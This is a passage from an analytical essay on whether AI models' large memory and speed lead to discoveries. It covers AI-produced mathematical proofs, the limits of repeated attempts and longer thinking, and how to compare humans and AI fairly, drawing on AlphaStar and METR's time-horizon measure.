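Amodei said he didn't really have an answer. He thought models already had the creativity of an ordinary person, enough to write a sonnet in the style of Cormac McCarthy, but were not yet skilled enough for big discoveries. He expected them to do well in biology, where knowing many facts helps, and thought they were close to being able to combine those facts. In 2023, the economist Alex Tabarrok joked that models had made discoveries and "we just haven't asked them". He later sounded less sure in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh’s Question*, where he passed on Patel's report that nobody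 had given a good answer.

### Happy, hapless and perhaps

In *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Patel put the question to the blogger Scott Alexander and to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. The two had just published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of rapid AI progress.

Alexander rejected the claim about people. English speakers know the words "happy", "hapless", "happen" and "perhaps", but hardly any notice that all four come from an old word for luck until they read it in an etymological dictionary. Then the connection seems obvious. Checking a connection is much easier than finding it, but still isn't trivial, because some words look related and aren't. "Isle" and "island", for instance, have different origins.

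Patel answered with the example of the archaeologist David Anthony, author of *The Horse, the Wheel, and Language*. Languages from India to Europe have related words for things like wheels and carts. People have had wheels for only about 6,000 years, so those languages must have split from a common ancestor after wheels appeared. Genetic evidence later pointed to the Yamnaya, herders who lived on the steppe north of the Black Sea. Patel asked why a model that knows all the same words should be excused for not making inferences like Anthony's.

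Alexander replied that Anthony was a genius who had thought about the subject for years and had probably come across the right Indian and European words together at some point. Marija Gimbutas had also proposed a homeland on the steppe before him, in the 1950s. Anthony's case shows that people can make such connections, but it is weak evidence about what a moderately intelligent person with a huge memory could do. Alexander's own example has a weakness too, because most people never look for the origins of words and may have missed "hap" only because they weren't trying.

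Kokotajlo thought the same might be true of models. A language model's basic training rewards it for predicting text, which does little to encourage it to look for unnoticed links between facts. He also doubted that anyone had seriously tried to build software that would direct models to do this, though Patel believed Google DeepMind had. When Kokotajlo conceded that training a model to make discoveries would be difficult to set up, Patel said that might be a reason to expect slower progress.

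Patel then argued that if models fail to use their enormous memory only because they lack general intelligence, adding general intelligence should produce enormous gains all at once. Kokotajlo agreed that *AI 2027* barely allowed for such gains.

The models' stored knowledge was already useful in a more modest way, by saving people time. A senior AI researcher had told Patel that models saved four to eight hours a week on subjects the researcher knew well, but around 24 hours a week on unfamiliar ones. This is one person's estimate, but it fits the idea that access to information mostly saves people the work of learning what others already know.

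The pseudonymous essayist Gwern offers a different explanation in *LLM Daydreaming*. A model's connections don't change after training, so it can't learn from its own work. Gwern compares it to a person with amnesia who can't form new memories, and knows of no such person who has produced a major new idea. People also keep thinking when they aren't working on anything, which very occasionally produces a good idea, while a chatbot does nothing until someone sends it a prompt.

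### Counting the pairs

A larger memory makes more connections possible, and also gives a thinker more of them to consider. Someone who knows 100 million facts could combine them in

10⁸ × (10⁸ − 1) / 2 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁵

pairs. At one pair a second, without sleep, going through them all would take about 160 million years. At a speedup of a million it would take 160 years of clock time.

| Pairs the thinker considers | At normal speed | Speedup of 1,000 | Speedup of 1,000,000 |
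|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 160 million years | 160,000 years | 160 years |
| One in a thousand | 160,000 years | 160 years | 58 days |
| One in a million | 160 years | 58 days | 83 minutes |

Selection and speed are interchangeable in this table. Ignoring 999,999 of every million pairs without thinking about them saves as much time as thinking a million times faster. But storing more facts makes the problem worse, because ten times as many facts make a hundred times as many pairs.

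Pairs are also easier to search than larger combinations. Swanson's idea about fish oil connected three things: a disease, thick blood and a food that thins it. A hundred million facts make about 1.7 × 10²³ triples, and checking them all at a million a second would take longer than the Earth has existed.

Gwern proposes a background loop that picks two random facts from a model's memory and prompts the model to look for a link that isn't obvious. A second prompt has the model judge the result, and the loop stores anything good in the memory, where it can be paired with other facts. Triples don't need a separate search, because a useful pair, once stored, can later be paired with a third fact. Most of the thinking would be wasted, and Gwern suggests that users might have to pay up to 20 times as much, which Gwern calls a "daydreaming tax".

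The calculations above count against random sampling, and so do errors in judging the pairs. A judge that wrongly approved one worthless pair in a million would approve about five billion of them over the whole set. Alexander considered a similar scheme, in which a model compares words and notes the likely matches on a scratch pad. He expected there to be too many combinations to check unless the model was better at choosing where to look. Gwern worries that the best connections may lie between facts that seem unrelated, in which case a model that looked only where matches seemed likely would miss them.

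### The discoveries of 2026

Models have since made major discoveries, and most of the famous ones are in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI system disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. In July a mathematician used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, another well-known problem.

Then, in September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up until, according to the equations, its speed becomes infinite in a finite time, even though the fluid starts at rest and the outside force is smooth.

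About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem, and they reached the answer about 88 hours after the first one started. If all of them ran the whole time, that adds up to 880,000 hours, or about a century, of agent time. They wrote roughly 130 billion tokens, which would take a person about 770 years to read without stopping.

Credit for the result is disputed. OpenAI began the effort after hearing rumours that turned out to concern Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. The two had used language models to help prove a similar result for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI acknowledges that they proved that result first, and denies that its researchers or agents saw their unpublished work. It can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic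 math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the wider worry about whether researchers can safely use an AI company's tools on unpublished work.

The dispute matters here because the more of the route people had already found, the weaker the proof is as evidence that a model can make connections unaided. According to Scientific American, the approach Buckmaster and Alpöge followed came from Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who saw that the outside force, a term most experts left out as unimportant, might be enough to make the equations break down. OpenAI's proof also depends on such a force, and the company's agents could read a stored copy of the internet.

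Humans contributed less to a result from November. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026), gives a method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. The best earlier method that didn't rely on random choices had an extra factor in its running time, which stays below about 5 for any network anyone could build, but nobody had managed to remove it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says this was a huge open problem for decades and that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, spent about two years on it. Khanna and colleagues write that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They checked, simplified and clarified the argument.

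On the same day, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture by Leslie Valiant. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a number computed from a square table of other numbers, and holds that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's width. From a first look, Aaronson thought the two proofs were alike. Both compress something in a very unobvious way and finish with diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor introduced in 1891. People in the field knew the technique, but nobody had found the steps to make it work here. Two systems that learned from much the same literature may tend to find the same route, just as models that learned from the same text often make the same mistakes.

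### What the models had besides knowledge

The models of 2023 had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, so additional text is unlikely to explain most of the change. Newer models may have been larger and trained on more text, so the comparison isn't clean, but several other things also changed.

One was training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and whatever led to a good result is made more likely next time. Alex Wei, an OpenAI researcher, described it to Scientific American in 2025 as rewarding good behaviour and penalising bad. A model that has attempted many proofs this way should be better at choosing which of a thousand possible next steps to try. Kokotajlo had asked whether anyone had trained models to do what they were failing to do. That kind of training is relatively easy to arrange in mathematics, because a computer can often check the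 answer.

The agents' work on Navier–Stokes must have depended mostly on choosing which facts to combine, because they could have tried only a tiny share of the possible combinations. If considering one pair of facts takes 1,000 tokens, 130 billion tokens cover 130 million pairs, or about one in 38 million of the pairs that 100 million facts would make.

Checking each step also helped. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. The chance that the whole proof is right is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. But if each wrong step is rejected as soon as the model writes it, the model needs to write only about 1,010 steps to finish. Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs, does roughly this, though it can't detect when a correct step doesn't help complete the proof. Translating the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and verifying it took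 another 17 hours.

OpenAI also used copies of the AI to pursue both possible answers at the same time. It asked some groups of agents to prove that the equations never break down, and others to prove that they can.

| Result | Agents | Working time | Total agent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler equations, no outside force | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | About 7 months |
| Navier–Stokes equations | About 10,000 | About 88 hours | About 100 years |
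| Average result released in October | One, for most results | About 3 hours | About 3 hours |

Individually, the Navier–Stokes agents weren't especially fast. Each wrote about 41 tokens a second on average, or around 1,850 words a minute, nearly eight times as fast as a person reads. The century came mostly from the number of agents. They also worked alone most of the time. Each sent the others about three messages an hour, or one for every 48,000 or so tokens it wrote.

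People also steered the agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* calls the agents autonomous but says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. When a smaller group solved the Euler problem, OpenAI's staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best insights from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had received this sort of help.

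### Three hours instead of a century

In October the same line of work produced results with much less computation. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had settled more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September. Two weeks later OpenAI released results on 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a product that any subscriber could use. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most of the results came from one agent answering one prompt.

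Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate that this comes to between 1 and 20 million tokens per result, or very roughly $100 to $1,000. Navier–Stokes took at least 6,500 times as many tokens, and Axios reports that OpenAI's executives put its cost in the "millions of dollars". About 63% of the 372 results settle the whole problem, and another 27% settle special cases. Leech and colleagues consider at least three of the results worthy of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics.

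This supports Tabarrok's joke, since for hundreds of problems, someone with the right model did only have to ask. But people had already done a large part of the selection by choosing what to ask. They had spent decades deciding which questions were worth answering, and each question narrowed down which of the things the model knew might matter. Patel had wanted models to notice connections that nobody had asked about, as a person with a full memory might while reading about something else, and working through a list of open problems doesn't test that.

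The results also suggest that models draw on a very wide range of earlier work. One result is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that fast methods can't find even slightly better approximate answers to many practical problems. Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, first reacted by saying that it mentioned a lot of previous work without explaining why that work applied (quoted in Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Lean had certified the proof, but Aaronson thought that hardly anyone yet understood it, or almost any of the others.

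### Giving the same model more time

Researchers can vary a trained model's inference-time compute, the computation it does when someone gives it a problem, while keeping its knowledge and habits the same. This is the closest anyone has come to giving a fixed mind more time to think.

Thinking times have grown quickly. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* that the company's o1 model thought for seconds, its Deep Research tool for minutes, and the model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Sheryl Hsu, who worked on that last model, told Scientific American that the extra time brought surprising gains. But the three systems also differed in their training, so we can't tell from comparing them how much of the improvement came from longer thinking.

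For repeated attempts, the expected gain is easy to work out. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, and something can recognise a correct answer, then after *k* attempts the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
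| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A weaker model can therefore match a stronger one by trying more often. With a 1% chance per attempt, it needs about eleven attempts to do as well as one attempt at 10%, so it is cheaper if each attempt costs less than about a tenth as much. At 0.01%, it would need more than a thousand attempts. If the model has no chance because it never produces the idea the problem needs, more attempts won't help, as with the dog at the chessboard. Unlike with the dog, though, a chance of zero looks the same from the outside as a chance of one in a million.

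An experiment from May 2026 showed a similar pattern. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) describes an elaborate agent that solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. A basic agent, which had a language model write a proof, checked it in Lean and tried again if it failed, solved the same nine. Repeated attempts made up for its simpler method, though it cost more than the elaborate agent on the hardest problems.

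In another test, weaker AI systems didn't catch up with the strongest one by thinking for longer. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* gave each of five systems $300 to spend on each of 68 Erdős problems, which were chosen for interest and difficulty and were still open in August 2026. A cheaper model can do more thinking for $300, so weaker systems had some chance to compensate. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. Two successes are limited evidence, since a system exactly as good as GPT-6 Astra would have had about a 13% chance of solving none.

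Adamczewski and Bloom ran their test partly in response to the mathematician Terence Tao, who had complained that most evidence about AI in mathematics didn't come from controlled studies. "Successes are announced and failures are not," as Tao put it, and outsiders seldom learn how much computing a result took or how much people helped. Leaving out failures makes extra thinking look cheaper than it is. At $300 a problem, Chaudhuri's agent would have cost about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each problem solved. OpenAI did disclose that it had tried about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results. If each failure cost as much as each success, the cost per result was about eleven times the average that OpenAI gave.

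Nobody has published what would happen if the model had three more hours, or a century, on each of the roughly 3,600 problems it didn't solve. It would presumably solve some of them. Measuring how many more it solved as its time increased would show the value of speed better than any list of successes, since everything else about the model could stay the same.

### When more thinking hurts

When nothing can recognise a correct answer, extra thinking can make a model more or less accurate, depending on how often each answer is right. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question many times and goes with the majority. If each answer is right 60% of the time, the majority of 11 answers is right 75% of the time and the majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. But if each answer is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 11 is right 25% of the time and the majority of 101 only 2%, so the extra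 thinking makes the model more consistently wrong.

A single long train of thought can go wrong in other ways. Lee and colleagues found that models became less accurate when they reasoned for longer over distracting text, which may be one example. Each extra step adds a chance of error, and a model that treats its own mistake as fact will build on it. People have similar trouble. Oskamp's judges grew more confident about Joseph Kidd with every page, and the knapsack packers on stimulants worked for longer without packing any better.

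Checking protects some of the mathematicians' results from this, but not all. Leech and colleagues report that within days of the October release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. At that point, 42% of the results had a complete Lean certificate. Outside mathematics and programming, a thinker often has no tool like Lean. One of the OpenAI researchers warned Scientific American that the tasks people want more general AI to do will be less clearly defined and harder to mark right or wrong.

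### How far a model resembles a sped-up person

Some of this extra thinking comes from working in parallel rather than thinking faster. A person who thought 1,000 times faster would still follow one line of thought. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes Google as saying that its entry for the 2025 olympiad explored several possible solutions at once and combined them, which is closer to hiring a team than to speeding up one person. The Navier–Stokes effort used a team of 10,000. OpenAI also replaced the model partway through that effort with a version that had received more training, which is comparable to giving a person a better brain rather than speeding up the one they have.

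Memory is another difference. A sped-up person would spend a subjective century learning and end it a different thinker, whereas a model with frozen connections starts each session with the same abilities and carries over only what it can read. The agents partly got around this by writing messages and summaries that let the group build on earlier work. Gwern was right that a frozen model can't remember, but good notes were enough for at least some major discoveries.

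Kokotajlo's forecasts treat thinking speed as one of four limits on AI research. In his interview with Patel, he listed the others as the number of researchers, the computing power they have for experiments, and "research taste", or a sense of which experiments are worth running. In his scenario, AI researchers go from thinking 20 times as fast as people to 90 times as fast. After that, he expects more speed to add very little, because taste and computing power would limit progress. He also assumes that extra copies of the AI researchers bring sharply diminishing returns. Patel made the same point by citing an old saying that Napoleon was worth 40,000 soldiers and adding that ten Napoleons would still not be worth 400,000.

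Models had the memory for years before they made discoveries of this kind, which counts against the idea that memory is enough by itself. Nobody has tested whether Patel's moderately intelligent person, with common sense and a perfect memory, would make such discoveries. The early models' failure doesn't show that the person would fail, because those models were worse than most people at other things, such as noticing that an argument had gone wrong.

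Patel had also asked about medicine, but the great successes have come in mathematics, where a proof can be checked without testing anything on patients. Lean took 17 hours to confirm the Navier–Stokes proof, while Swanson waited two years for the first trial of fish oil.

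## What is a fair comparison between a human and an AI?

OpenAI's agents put about a century of combined work into the Navier–Stokes problem, and they could consult a stored copy of the internet. A mathematician might object that anyone with a century and the whole literature would have solved it too. People say similar things about chess programs and exam scores. They argue that if a person with an AI's speed and knowledge would outdo the AI, then the AI's success is due to those advantages rather than its intelligence.

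*How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations* makes a version of this argument. It points out that AI systems have far more storage, computing power and speed than people, so they can use methods that people may not regard as intelligent, such as searching a vast number of lines of play in chess. It proposes also considering how efficiently each system works when two perform about equally well across many tasks, but says that nobody has a clear way to do so.

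### The handicap inference

We can call this argument the handicap inference, after the handicaps that let unequal golfers compete. Suppose, for simplicity, that a score is the sum of points for quality of thought and points for speed and knowledge. The person gets 6 points for quality and 1 for speed and knowledge, for a total of 7, while the AI gets 4 + 5 = 9. With the AI's speed and knowledge, the person would get 6 + 5 = 11 and win.

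In this example, the AI owes its lead to speed and knowledge, and the person thinks better, but the AI still gets 4 points for quality of thought. The inference can rank two minds with equal resources, but it can't show that the lower-ranked one has no intelligence.

The inference also depends on knowing that the person would win. The chess evidence suggests that extra time would help people, but nobody knows what an ordinary person who remembered everything on record would discover. And abilities don't simply add up, because extra time may help one mind more than another.

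Whether any of this matters depends on what the comparison is for.

| What the comparison measures | Typical question | What has to be equal | Does the handicap inference apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical power | Who can repair this program by Friday? | Nothing | No, because the AI really will have its speed and knowledge on Friday |
| Quality of thought | Who would find the better repair with the same time and information? | Time and information | Yes |
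| Learning efficiency | Who would become a good programmer from fewer examples? | Experience | No, because the imagined person gets the knowledge without learning it |

Chollet defines intelligence as something close to learning efficiency. Someone could accept the handicap inference and still think AI will take over most programming, or reject it and still think AI learns badly.

### When a mind can't show what it knows

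Psychologists who study infants and animals often have to work out whether a mind lacks an ability or just can't show it. They call the underlying ability competence and the observed behaviour performance. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that anyone comparing people with machines should make the same distinction.

Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. To test what babies know without requiring skilled hands, experimenters put on puppet shows in which an object either rests on a surface or floats with nothing under it. Babies look longer at the floating object, which suggests that they expected it to fall, as adults would.

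A comparison under equal conditions can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn to speak, but that might be only because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds, so researchers taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, so the vocal tract was probably not the only obstacle.

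To make comparisons with machines fair, Firestone suggests giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. An image classifier, for instance, has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it may call a meaningless pattern an armadillo, whereas a person could say that it looks like nothing. Zhou and Firestone gave people a restricted choice of labels too, and reported that people often picked the machine's answer. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reanalysed the full set of responses and found much less agreement between people and the machine than Zhou and Firestone had reported.

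Firestone counts differences in hardware speed among the constraints a fair comparison has to allow for, and treats limited working memory as a constraint on performance. This gives the handicap inference some support, because slowness could hide what a person is capable of, as clumsiness hides what a baby knows.

### Excuses for machines and for people

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, think that researchers apply the distinction between performance and ability mostly in one direction. Researchers are quick to doubt that an AI's good results reflect real ability, but slower to ask whether something unrelated to ability caused its bad ones. Millière and Rathkopf call overlooking such causes auxiliary oversight.

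One example is a test of grammar in which a verb has to agree with a subject several clauses away. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on the hardest sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had been tested on.

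The required answer format can matter as much as the instructions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that can't answer in the required format when asked about someone's false belief, but may still assign a higher probability to the right ending of the story than to the wrong one.

Millière and Rathkopf also count too little computation as a possible cause of misleading failures. In their example, someone making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars needed larger jars because something was too big, and a model had to complete the sentence by naming what was too big. After a few steps of internal computation, the model favoured the wrong answer, "jars". More steps, with no change in training, led it to favour the right one, "glow sticks".

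A comparison of quality between a human and an AI has to specify how much thinking each may do. Defenders of the thought experiment can argue that if a model that needs more steps to solve a problem already has the ability to solve it, then so does a person who would solve it after a year of thought. But this standard is useless without some limit on time. A simple program that generates every possible proof in order of length and checks each one will eventually find a proof of any theorem that has one. With unlimited time, it would count as at least as good at proving theorems as any mathematician.

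The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that an AI lacks real ability whenever it solves a task differently from people. They would not call a system competent at addition if it only looked up memorised sums, because it would fail on new ones. But a system that had learned a general method would be competent, even if no person adds that way. On this view, a critic who dismisses a chess program because it wins by searching millions of positions would also have to show that this method fails on new kinds of positions.

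*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "human-level" performance, which matches people's accuracy, from "human-like" performance, which also resembles people's mistakes and doubts. An AI that proves theorems by non-human methods can be human-level without being human-like. People who draw the handicap inference often confuse the two and discount a result because its method is unfamiliar.

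A fair test also needs a measured human baseline. Ying and colleagues gave 117 people questions from nine AI benchmarks on topics such as humour, irony and social situations. On average, the participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, which asks whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing, so a model with a perfect score there would disagree with most people.

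*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an exaggerated picture of human ability. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* gives the example of bending a wire into a hook, which researchers tend to assume is easy for people. Many tasks assumed to be easy turn out to be surprisingly hard when researchers test people on them. A claim about what an ordinary person would do with an AI's memory could easily exaggerate human ability in the same way.

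### What people bring

If fairness means removing advantages that one side didn't earn, people would have to give up many of theirs. They inherit eyes, hands and a brain that evolution has shaped for moving around in the physical world, and they have practised using them since birth. In a January 2026 post for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, one of its researchers estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet would succeed about half the time at real-world coffee-making tasks that take a person only two minutes. The best models of the time could handle software tasks that take people hours, but when they had to look at and use a computer screen, they could manage only tasks 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because they saw poorly.

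In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues took away some of the advantages people have when they learn a new video game. They changed the appearance of a simple game with ladders, spikes and a key, but not its rules, so that players could no longer recognise the objects or guess what they did. People needed about two minutes to finish the original game and more than twenty to finish the altered one. Much of their apparent talent for learning a new game came from knowledge they already had.

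Tests like METR's also remove the advantage people usually get from experience in their own jobs. METR pays skilled programmers to attempt its tasks, gives them roughly the same instructions as the AI, and times them. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR's two-hour tasks are best compared with two hours' work by a new employee or a freelancer. An employee who already knew the code might be much quicker.

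*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* recommends considering the strengths and weaknesses of both people and the algorithm when designing a test, then giving both the same trials. But no test can equalise everything, and comparing a person without a body or a past to an AI without speed or stored knowledge would teach us nothing about either. Whoever designs the test has to choose which advantages to remove, and should base that choice on the purpose of the comparison.

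### StarCraft at human speed

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had to decide how fast to let its AI play StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies and fight without taking turns. In December 2018 its AlphaStar system beat two professional players, each by five games to none. It made about 280 actions a minute on average, fewer than either opponent, but critics pointed out that it could be inhumanly fast and precise in short bursts during battles. It could also see everything visible to its forces at once, while people had to move a camera around the map. In January 2019 a version that also had to move the camera lost a live match to one of the two professionals.

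Later that year, Oriol Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind described in *Nature* a version of AlphaStar that could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute, and had to use the camera. It still ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's European server, so inhuman speed can't have been the main reason it played well.

Limiting AlphaStar to 4.4 actions a second didn't make it equal to a human player. Zheng and Meister estimate a StarCraft professional's throughput at about 10 bits per second, which would be 2.3 bits per action at that rate. AlphaStar could put more information into each action by clicking on exactly the right spot every time.

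The limit also did not reduce AlphaStar's advantage in experience. Each agent in the 2018 version had played for up to 200 years of game time, while a professional who practised ten hours a day for ten years would have played for a little over four. In practical power, AlphaStar was better than almost everyone, and the capped matches suggest that its decisions were good even at about a human rate. But it learned less efficiently, needing roughly 50 times as much practice as a professional. Some of its skill also came from people, because it had started by imitating recordings of human games.

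### From two hours to thirty-two

The result of a fair contest between humans and AI can depend on how long it lasts. In 2024 Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues at METR published RE-Bench, seven machine-learning research tasks such as making a piece of code run faster without changing what it does. Sixty-one human experts made 71 attempts of eight hours each. The AI agents used models including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview.

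| Total time for each side | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher than the best agents |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agents |

The experts overtook the AI between two and eight hours, probably towards the end of that range, because their lead at eight hours was narrow. For the 32-hour comparison, the researchers took the best result from several separate attempts, so no expert worked for 32 hours straight.

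The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as the experts could, which explains their early lead. An expert might spend most of the first two hours reading the code. After that, the experts gained more from each extra hour than the agents did. For the handicap inference, this means that which side was better with equal resources depended on how much time they had. Someone would have concluded from a two-hour test that the agents thought better, but from a 32-hour test that the experts did.

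RE-Bench also shows why speed and quality are hard to separate in practice. Given equal time, a fast agent can try far more solutions. If RE-Bench had instead allowed both sides the same number of trials, the agents would have lost their early advantage, but the experts would still have had more time to think between trials.

These results are out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that current models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks.

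### What a 27-hour time horizon means

METR's best-known measure combines human time with AI success. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. METR first times people on each task, or estimates how long they would take. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. In its simplest form, the curve is

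chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If *b* were 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people just under seven hours, and 20% of the time on tasks that take 108 hours.

Kinniment and colleagues report that the longest horizons were about an hour in March 2025 and are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

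The horizon doesn't include the model's own working time, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for 27 hours or that it is as fast as a person. Two models that solved the same tasks would have the same horizon even if one took ten minutes per task and the other took a week. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they can often write the code in one go and have fewer things to look up.

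Completing more tasks of the same length doesn't raise the measure either. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as doing a one-hour task a thousand times. METR wants long tasks that can't be split among many workers, such as repairing a complicated system in which each repair reveals another fault. In that respect, the horizon measures how long a critical path an AI can follow.

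A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between them. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Giving it more attempts would help only with the last group, unless its failures on the second group were just bad luck.

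The human times are uncertain too. As of January, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In the original study, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, people earned bonuses for speed or success and failed if they had not finished within eight hours. METR averages only the successful attempts, which can make hard tasks look shorter than they are. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that counting the failures would raise time horizons by 28% to 47%.

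People also differ a lot from one another. ErnestScribbler finds that if METR's human times were all wrong by as much as its testers typically differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time is more reliable, since it changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

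Checkable software tasks also suit AI especially well, because developers can train models on similar ones. In its latest update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at designing tests. METR rated the best recent models "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

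Results from ordinary office work are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the group expects of its employees. If speed and stored knowledge were enough, these models should have passed easily, so the result suggests that they still lack something good employees have. That could be quality of thought or the experience of working somewhere for a year.

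### Learning from the same number of words

Language models look much worse when we compare learning. A child hears up to about 100 million words by the age of 13. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on roughly 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many. A child would need about 3.5 million years to hear that many at the same rate.

The ratio exaggerates the difference in some ways. Qwen3's training text included computer code and far more languages than the one or two a child usually learns. Children also learn by looking, touching and asking questions, which the word count doesn't include.

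*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, a speculative essay, doubts that these differences explain the gap. It argues that most sensory input is repetitive, and that people born blind or deaf often have normal fluid intelligence despite receiving much less of it. Children can choose what to learn, but they often choose to watch the same video hundreds of times. Robots have benefited from models trained on text, while training on robot data has done little for other abilities.

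The essay suggests that size matters. It estimates that the brain has very roughly 100 trillion adjustable connections and that GPT-3, a 2020 model, has about 0.1 trillion. Larger networks generally learn more from each example, so a network the size of the brain might need far less text. Nobody has yet trained such a network as the essay proposes, and a connection in a brain may not be equivalent to one in a model.

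The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train the best language model on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a child hears by age 13. Its tests mostly covered grammar and understanding sentences, and in 2023, its first year, the best entries outscored models trained on trillions of words. So a model can learn a lot of grammar from that many words, but it is much less clear that it could learn everything else a 13-year-old knows.

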